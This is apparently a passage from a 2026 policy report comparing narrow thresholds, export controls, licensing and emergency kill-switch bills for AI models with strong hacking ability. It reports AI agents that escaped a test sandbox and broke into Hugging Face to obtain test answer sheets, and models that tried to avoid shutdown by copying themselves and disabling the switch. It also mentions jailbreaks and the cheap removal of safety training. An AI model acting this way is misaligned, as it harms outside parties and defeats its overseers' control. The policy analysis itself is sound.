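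They would still have to choose between versions. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it enables a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It reaches Meta's first threshold if it can fully automate a break-in at a company whose network follows good security practice. A model that works well with a moderately skilled user but poorly alone could reach Amazon's threshold but not Meta's. Several policies also depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what these mean.

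Ball would set the threshold no lower than the hacking ability of the best open-weight model, and raise it whenever a better one appeared. Restricting a company's model makes little sense if attackers can download an equally capable one for free. He would test each model without safeguards, then with its trained refusals, then with the company's external filters as well, and combine the three scores. A developer could immediately release a new model that was better at everything except hacking.

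### The parts of a complete rule

No single proposal contains a whole narrow rule, but together they supply most of one. It would have seven steps.

1. **Trigger test.** The government publishes the abilities it tests and the score at which a model is covered. It can keep the individual tasks secret, as examiners do. The present order classifies the threshold itself, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that this may let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public.
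2. **Notice.** A developer whose model reaches the threshold tells the government before release. Officials confirm in writing that the rule applies and give their reasons.
3. **Time-limited review.** Officials test the model by a fixed deadline. If they miss it, the developer can go ahead, as in OpenAI's blueprint.
4. **Early access for defenders.** Organisations that maintain or protect important systems receive the model first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the government publish criteria for these trusted partners, based on the work they do.
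5. **Conditions on safeguards.** Officials can require protections against the ability that triggered the rule, such as a filter that stops unverified customers from obtaining exploits. They cannot attach conditions on other subjects.
6. **Automatic end.** The restriction lapses on a set date, or sooner if an open-weight model reaches the same level. To extend it, officials have to publish a new finding.
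7. **Appeal.** The developer can challenge the decision before people who did not make it.

The Federation's proposal also addresses the last step. The Federation objects that the NSA director controls both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

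### One model from test to release

Suppose a developer called Northgate finishes a model called Heron in early 2027. The names, dates and scores in this example are invented. The published test runs from 0 to 100, the best open-weight model scores 45, and the government has set the threshold at 60.

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Trigger test | Heron scores 84 without safeguards, 66 with trained refusals and 36 with refusals and filters. The average is 62. |
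| 3 March | Notice | Northgate reports the result. |
| 8 March | Review begins | Officials confirm in writing that Heron is covered. A 30-day review and a 90-day limit on the whole restriction both start. |
| 18 March | Appeal | Northgate's last day to challenge the decision. A separate panel would have ten days to rule. |
| 22 March | Early access | Software maintainers, hospitals and utilities that meet the published criteria receive Heron. |
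| 7 April | Safeguards | Officials finish the review and require a stronger filter against writing exploits for unverified customers. |
| 20 April | Release | With the new filter, the third score falls from 36 to 24 and the average to 58. Northgate puts Heron on general sale. |
| 6 June | Automatic end | The restriction would have lapsed on this date even if Northgate had not improved the filter. |

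The public waits seven weeks from the first test, and Northgate knows from the start what it has to do to shorten the wait. But the underlying model has not changed and would still score 84 without safeguards, so anyone who got past the new filter would have the same tool that worried officials in March.

How the three scores are combined matters as much as the threshold. With a simple average, a model that scored a perfect 100 without safeguards, 75 with trained refusals and 0 with filters added would pass at about 58. Ball leaves open the option of weighting the scores, and a cautious government would give more weight to the score without safeguards.

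If Northgate wanted to publish Heron's weights, only the 84 would count, because users could remove the safeguards. No filter would bring the model below the threshold, so Northgate would have to wait until 6 June or until a rival's open-weight model caught up. Once the weights were published, nobody could recall them. An automatic end to the restrictions is easier to defend for a model that stays on a company's servers, where officials can start a new review if something goes wrong.

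### A temporary export category

The government could build part of such a rule from existing regulations. The law firm Mayer Brown, which called the June export controls unprecedented, suggested that the Commerce Department could identify the technical parameters that make a model worrying and publish them under Export Control Classification Number 0Y521. Developers would then know in advance what level of ability concerns the government.

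This category temporarily covers technology that seems to need controls but is not yet on the department's permanent list. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) created it for items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that the Bureau wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Defense and State Departments must agree to each entry. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials consider applications case by case. An entry takes effect only when the Bureau publishes a description of the item in the Federal Register, and it expires after a year unless the Bureau extends it.

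The Bureau has used the category for AI before. In 2020 it added software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry covered only software "specially designed" for that purpose, so it did not cover other machine learning software. The Bureau later extended the control beyond its first year.

Unlike the letter to Anthropic, a 0Y521 entry would be public, apply to any company whose model fitted the description, and have an end date. But it would lack other parts of a narrow rule. The 2012 regulation excludes these classifications from the Bureau's normal appeals process. The Bureau also weakened the time limit it first proposed. Some companies complained that the proposed three-year maximum was too long, but the final version lets the under secretary extend an entry past three years if national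 security or foreign policy requires it.

The bigger problem is that export controls restrict access by nationality, so even a better-written one could lead a company to shut a model down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Export controls would suit the transfer of model weights abroad better than a chatbot with customers in a hundred countries.

### Laws that thresholds already trigger

California, New York and the European Union have laws that impose extra duties on developers above a threshold. All of these laws set the threshold mainly by the computing power used in training, and hacking is only one of the risks they cover.

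Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect as scheduled on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and has stricter requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Brookings, these larger companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year and describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The state can fine a company but cannot use the law to block a release.

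The law defines catastrophic risk with the same single-incident casualty and damage figures as the draft Frontier Act, as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* sets out. The incident must also happen in one of a few specified ways. For hacking, the model must engage in a cyberattack "without meaningful human intervention", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This wording excludes a lot. People stepped in at a few decision points in the 2025 espionage campaign, so lawyers could argue about whether a similar but far more destructive attack would count. The definition probably wouldn't cover a criminal who used a model as an expert assistant, although that danger is the reason for the first of the two thresholds AI companies commonly use.

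From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they deal with the risk of serious cyberattacks, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. Illinois has gone further on checking what companies publish with SB 315, a bill that Lehane describes as adding independent verification of important disclosures.

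The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them against simulated attacks and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model itself. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes it as a risk category.

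These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Supporters of narrow rules would normally call this power broad, even though a numerical threshold triggers it.

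No government has adopted the full narrow proposal. The American order's trigger comes closest because it concerns only hacking ability, but companies cannot see the threshold. The state and European laws publish their thresholds, but those thresholds can cover models with no unusual hacking ability. The duties in these laws also do not expire automatically.

### When narrow wording reaches too far

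Critics of narrow rules can point to an earlier attempt to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology and control their export under their own laws. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists. They were mainly concerned about companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

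The drafters tried to be precise. They defined intrusion software as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems and programs used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with this software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because then any victim with an infected laptop could have counted as an arms exporter. They also exempted debuggers and several other ordinary tools.

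Most exploits, including those that researchers write to prove to a software company that a flaw is serious, make a program run instructions from outside. The "technology" for developing intrusion software could include an explanation of how such an exploit works. Read literally, the text meant that a researcher might need an export licence to send a detailed bug report to a colleague abroad.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version that would have made the problem worse. It would have required licences for every destination except Canada, and the Bureau would have refused them by default for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. Security researchers and technology companies protested. Google said it might need thousands of licences because its security staff work across many countries and discuss vulnerabilities every day. The Bureau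 received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and never put the proposal into effect. In 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the international text.

Other members had already adopted it. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers would have shown new flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. HP cited the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the rules.

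The Wassenaar members fixed much of the text in December 2017. They replaced the broad reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes how an attacker directs software on a victim's machine. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and software that only provides basic updates. The Bureau issued a new American rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It allowed most exports of these tools without a licence, but kept restrictions on sales to certain governments and on exports to anyone the seller knows, or has reason to know, will use them to break into systems without permission.

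Supporters of narrow rules can fairly reply that the process worked. Researchers explained what was wrong, negotiators added exemptions that matched how defenders share information, and the final rule targeted the spyware trade much more closely. But more than eight years passed between the first text and a working American rule. American researchers escaped most of the harm because the Bureau had asked for comments before any rule took effect. Anthropic had no chance to comment beforehand in June 2026, and a 0Y521 entry would not guarantee one either. Under the 2012 regulation, industry advisers review a draft, but the entry applies as soon as the Bureau publishes the final rule.

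The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software was too broad from the start. A fixed threshold for AI models would instead become broader each year, because hacking ability rises along with general coding ability. A threshold that only one model crosses in spring could cover most leading models by the following winter. Ball's moving threshold would prevent this only if open-weight models kept improving at a similar pace. If they fell behind, the rule would gradually come to require a review of nearly every new frontier model, unless officials raised the threshold themselves.

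## The case for licensing and other broad controls

Supporters of broad controls think some AI models may be too dangerous to release. They doubt that officials can set the right threshold in advance, or that every company will cooperate when its model crosses one. They want the government to be able to block a dangerous model's release or remove it from the market, even if the developer objects.

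People in the industry proposed licensing well before models could hack like experts. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate his company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included one in a bipartisan plan. OpenAI has since moved away from this position, and the testing body proposed in its 2026 blueprint could not block a release. Anthropic, which had backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, went further in June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to stop releases.

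### Why voluntary review and thresholds might fail

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Governments do not let manufacturers decide alone when an aeroplane or a drug is ready for sale. Mistakes with open-weight models are also permanent. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model for less than $200 of computing power. They would let only vetted organisations use the most capable models and would not let anyone download those models.

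Voluntary review also depends on the company accepting the result. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Sacks called the export controls a reluctant last resort. Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the draft executive order in May, so he is an unlikely source of support for compulsory powers. Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was, but accounts from both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn, and it stayed available until the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Rozenshtein, a law professor, concludes that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process.

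A threshold for hacking would also miss other dangers. Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber ability, while Amodei expects that biological risks may come soon, followed by risks from models acting on their own. Leicht and Phillips-Robins explain that biological risks would be harder to deal with. Software companies could use a few weeks of early access to Mythos to patch their flaws, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would therefore prepare tests and defences early. Supporters of licensing also want the government to have a power that already covers the next danger when it appears.

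### Approval, suspension and classification

Broad controls can apply before a model's release, after it, or to the research behind it.

Under approval regulation, a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. They argue that deployment licences alone may not be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release, or a company could use an unreleased model to develop products that it sells.

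A standing power to suspend models lets developers decide whether to release a model but allows officials to restrict it later. Most models would never face a suspension order, and officials would not have to review every model. But they can act only once they notice a problem, and they cannot suspend copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme in which government agencies could classify AI research, even if a company or university had done it. Publishing that research would then carry penalties similar to those for publishing other classified information. The paper's precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research. Physicists had begun keeping such research secret before there was a law. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, and probably the most important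 showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

Classification is poorly suited to controlling hacking ability. Hacking skill comes with general coding ability, so officials would have to classify methods for making models better programmers, which every major AI company is working on. Nuclear secrecy also worked partly because a bomb needs rare materials and large factories. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the basic nuclear science was public before the war. They expect free-speech law to be the largest obstacle to classifying AI research.

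### How approval would work

Mark and Scher would require government approval before training a model, before publishing its weights, and before letting customers use it through a company's servers. No country has such a system for hacking ability, but their paper and earlier licensing proposals suggest how one would work. Heron, the invented model that Northgate put on sale under a narrow rule after a better filter lowered its score to 58, can again serve as an example.

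Under approval regulation, Northgate would apply for permission before training Heron. It would describe the planned model, how it would protect the weights from theft and how it would test for dangerous abilities. American law similarly requires permission to build a nuclear reactor and to operate it.

After training Heron, Northgate would submit evidence that the model was safe to release. This would include test results, an analysis of who might misuse the model and how, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Officials or outside experts would check the evidence.

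Approval regulation would put the burden of proof on Northgate. Under the narrow rule, Northgate could sell Heron once its score fell below 60, or if officials missed their deadline. Under approval regulation, a score of 58 would help but would not guarantee approval. Officials could refuse because Heron still scored 84 without safeguards, and Northgate could not sell it while they were undecided.

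The agency could also approve Heron with conditions. Blumenthal and Hawley would have made licences depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Officials might also restrict Heron's hacking abilities to verified customers.

After Heron's release, officials would continue to monitor it by auditing Northgate and reading the company's incident reports. The company might need fresh approval before giving the model new tools or training it further. If someone found a jailbreak that defeated the filter, the agency could withdraw the licence until Northgate fixed the problem.

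### The comparison with drug approval

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order to make sure new models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the tech industry and other White House officials resisted the idea. The order Trump signed four weeks later set up a voluntary process instead.

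Hassett's comparison works well for the burden of proof, because a drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA also sees a drug at several stages, from early research to monitoring after sale, and Mark and Scher think that seeing AI models at similar stages would help a regulator avoid surprises.

The comparison with drug approval works less well for the evidence that testing provides. A clinical trial measures how a fixed compound affects patients, and nobody in the trial is trying to make the drug cause harm, whereas some users of a hacking model would be trying to cause harm with it. A harmful reaction in one patient out of 10,000 might be acceptable for a valuable drug, but an attacker can send a model 10,000 requests and needs only one to succeed. Developers also keep updating their models, while an approved drug remains the same compound.

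Drug approval is also far too slow to copy directly. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in June, so even a six-month review could end after the model's successor was ready. Amodei wants drug regulators to speed up, and uses aviation as his main template for regulating AI.

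The rules for drug trials deserve more attention in this debate. A company generally has to submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. These rules exist because the test itself can do harm, as an AI test did in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' offensive cyber capability and had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters later reported that an agent had also compromised a client of another technology company, Modal.

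Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets for their test. Rep. Ted Lieu's office blames GPT-5.6 Sol in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), saying the model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during testing.

Requiring approval before release would probably not have prevented the break-in. CAISI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had made it generally available a week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A regulator deciding on release would have looked mainly at the customer product, which had safeguards, but the harm came from a test OpenAI ran without them. Developers also run such tests before releasing a model, so an accident can happen before a regulator decides.

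A licence to develop models could have covered the test. Mark and Scher point out that nuclear regulators require reactors to have features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest measures such as air-gapping, which means physically disconnecting a system from outside networks. But a written promise to isolate OpenAI's agents would not have been enough, because the sandbox was already supposed to contain them. Inspectors would have had to check the test environment themselves.

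### Amodei's power to block deployment

Amodei published his essay on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. He wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If testing showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. He models this on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before manufacturers can sell the planes.

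Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review it. An agency could seek fines, stop a company from deploying more models until it fixed a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

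The framework is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. Aircraft designs must be certified before use, but the framework does not require an evaluator's approval before each model release. Anthropic also offers several options for the blocking power and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if the company broke the rules on reports and evaluations, or if the company's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. If the evaluator missed such a risk, officials might be unable to act.

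The risk reports in Anthropic's framework would cover models that a company uses internally, so an evaluator might have noticed weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before July. But the framework counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Unless the break-in qualified in another way, OpenAI would not have had to report it to the agency.

Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four listed risks, so it could miss a fifth, just as a cyber threshold misses biological risks. This also weakens one of the arguments for broad controls, though Anthropic expects that lawmakers may need to update the list. The proposal is therefore a compromise between a narrow rule and the wider discretion that other supporters want.

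### Emergency powers in Congress

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner criticises the administration's secret process but accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a model. Conner suggests that Congress may have to give the president a clear, temporary power to do so. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Conner wants these protections to apply whichever law an administration uses.

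The Frontier Act, a House bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, would create a power of this kind for the Commerce Secretary. Under the text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would have several stages:

- The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent.
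- The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supported the order.
- A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would need a new finding based on current facts each time.
- The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Before then, courts could hear only constitutional claims.

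Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, though they might argue that they were acting on a different concern, such as foreign spying.

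The Frontier Act would apply to the Hugging Face incident better than most proposals because it covers developers' internal use of models. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours. The largest developers would also have to hire government-licensed verifiers to assess their internal use at least every six months. An emergency order would be harder to justify, because the bill sets high casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk. Officials would have to argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might soon do something much worse, and even then the order could only stop a second attack.

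The AI Kill Switch Act, by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the government could order a shutdown of models it considers too dangerous. The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower, allowing the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage would also count.

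A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. Unlike the Frontier Act, the bill sets no end date for an order.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 shutdown, but the text may cover neither. The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once they attacked an outside company, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The Fable 5 jailbreak is also hard to bring under the bill, because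 it involved people getting around safeguards and nobody had reported large-scale harm. Semafor also raises the practical problem that models have already tried to avoid shutdown, including by copying themselves and disabling the switch.

The sponsors introduced both bills on 23 July. The House referred the Frontier Act to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act by the end of the year, according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Both bills will expire unless they pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The record in the states is discouraging for supporters, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had made little progress, while milder ones close to existing industry practice became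 law.

### China's approval system

China already has a broad approval system for AI services. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, writes that the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it required all public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. According to Loesel, registration was meant to be a light requirement, but officials began withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and conformed to "core socialist values". The government can now veto both the AI products people use and the content those products may produce.

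Loesel is a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, and uses China as a warning against government review in the United States. Still, Loesel's description shows that a government can require approval for a whole class of AI services.

Chinese officials built their approval system largely to control what AI services tell the public, so its existence does not show that such a system controls hacking. A model could satisfy officials politically and still be good at breaking into networks. The system did not stop Moonshot AI from launching Kimi K3 and planning to publish its weights, despite the weak safeguards that foreign testers found. A government that wanted to use approval to limit hacking would need reviewers who tested for hacking ability and rules that covered published weights.

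### Delay and capture

Critics of licensing worry that approvals would take too long. Mark and Scher, who consider approval regulation sound policy, agree that slow government procedure is its largest obstacle. They still want a system in place before a disaster. The United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and they fear that acting only after a similar accident with advanced AI could be too late.

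Supporters have suggested ways to reduce delay. Anthropic would let private evaluators do much of the testing, so that a small agency would not have to examine every model itself. The Frontier Act would allow emergency orders without lengthy rule-making. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues in Lieu's press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects companies that can shut down their AI agents to win customers in riskier markets. His argument is a reasonable defence of a shutdown power, which imposes little burden until someone uses it. It is a weaker defence of approval regulation, which would delay even safe models.

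Another objection is capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules to protect itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's framework would exempt developers below its size and spending thresholds and require the agency to hold models with similar abilities to the same standards. The exemption answers part of the criticism, but a growing competitor would face the full cost of compliance once it outgrew the exemption.

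Loesel also worries that a government that controls model releases can demand favours from companies. Conner shares this concern but thinks the administration already has this power through its informal process, and that a law could limit it.

Private evaluators could be captured too. Anthropic warns that companies may look for the most lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The Frontier Act would let the largest developers choose their own verifiers from among those licensed by the government. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, but the verifier would still depend on the developer for its next contract.

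## The case for putting defence first, and how much time limits buy

Some security experts think the dispute over thresholds and licences is a distraction. They expect attackers to have today's best hacking ability within a year, through open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. They want governments to focus on fixing software, making systems harder to break and learning what the new models do. Their case depends on how long a government can keep a hacking ability from attackers, and how much software defenders fix in that time.

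### Repair before restriction

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) sets out this position most fully. The Washington think tank cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It concluded in June that an open model with Mythos's abilities would be widely available within a year. It argues that restrictions would therefore work only briefly, while taking attention and money from defences that would last. It also fears that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

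The Stimson Center's main concern is patching. People still have to fix the vulnerabilities that Mythos finds, and they already struggle to keep up with the reports they receive. The center wants faster patching procedures, more resources where repairs are slowest, and tools that detect break-ins from unusual behaviour, which can work even when nobody knows about the flaw. It criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks.

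The proposed cut is good evidence that the government was neglecting defence, but not that limits on models caused the neglect. CAISI's budget is less than $10 million, so ending its testing would pay for very little patching. Restrictions probably compete with defence more for officials' attention than for money.

Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cyber coordinator, thinks the time gained is too short to justify the burden on defenders. "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years on this," he says in CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* Daniel now heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share information about attacks. They report that attackers are using AI to work faster and on a slightly larger scale, but have not yet seen the flood of attacks that analysts predicted.

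Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, advises the government to wait for data. Uren wants it to count the zero-days that each new model uncovers, track how serious they are and whether software makers fix them, and find out what older and open-weight models can do. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, built software around older and open-weight models and used them to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. Uren infers that a 90-day hold on the newest models would achieve less than officials hope, because experts can get similar results from older ones. But rediscovering a bug is easier for someone who knows where to look, so the experiment does not prove that the older models would have found these bugs first.

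Woodward and Rogoyski give another reason to start with defence. Basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins, and the AI-run campaigns they examined exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Fixing these problems helps against every model and against human hackers. Woodward and Rogoyski judged in August that AI did not yet give attackers a way into well-kept systems.

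But newer tests suggest that good basic security may protect organisations less as models improve. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security controls in every run they completed. Unlike in an earlier simulation, AISI had not planted a way in. However, it had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help.

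### How far open-weight models trail

Much of the debate about timing relies on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that require ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times through The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

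The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks it matched the leading closed models from February, four months earlier. On the simulated network it got about as far as a model from November 2025, nearly seven months earlier. These gaps come from different tests, so they are not the two ends of a margin of error. AISI is more confident in the four-month gap because it has more short tasks than simulated networks.

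The range also fits the best open-weight model better than the rest. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been the best of its time. CyberScoop extends the estimate to "open source and foreign" models generally, although AISI reported recent results for only these two, both Chinese and open-weight.

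Other estimates are similar but not identical:

- CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model at hacking. In overall ability it matched one from December 2025.
- In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five areas of ability.
- Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, suggested five to seven months for open models, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.
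- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. For hacking alone, its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer one.

In AISI's July study, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

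By December, AISI had part of the answer. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's newest model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and about seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. The Stimson Center's forecast of a year was, if anything, too long.

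AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed about the same. Closed models had also improved, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model as strong as GPT-6 Astra should appear in the first half of 2027.

### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of an earlier Moonshot model, shows that the lag depends on the task. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, the assessment came out on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July.

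The testers used ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. The model earns credit for each stage of building an exploit, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to running arbitrary code.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above K3 |
| Exploits that could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
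| Average steps on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

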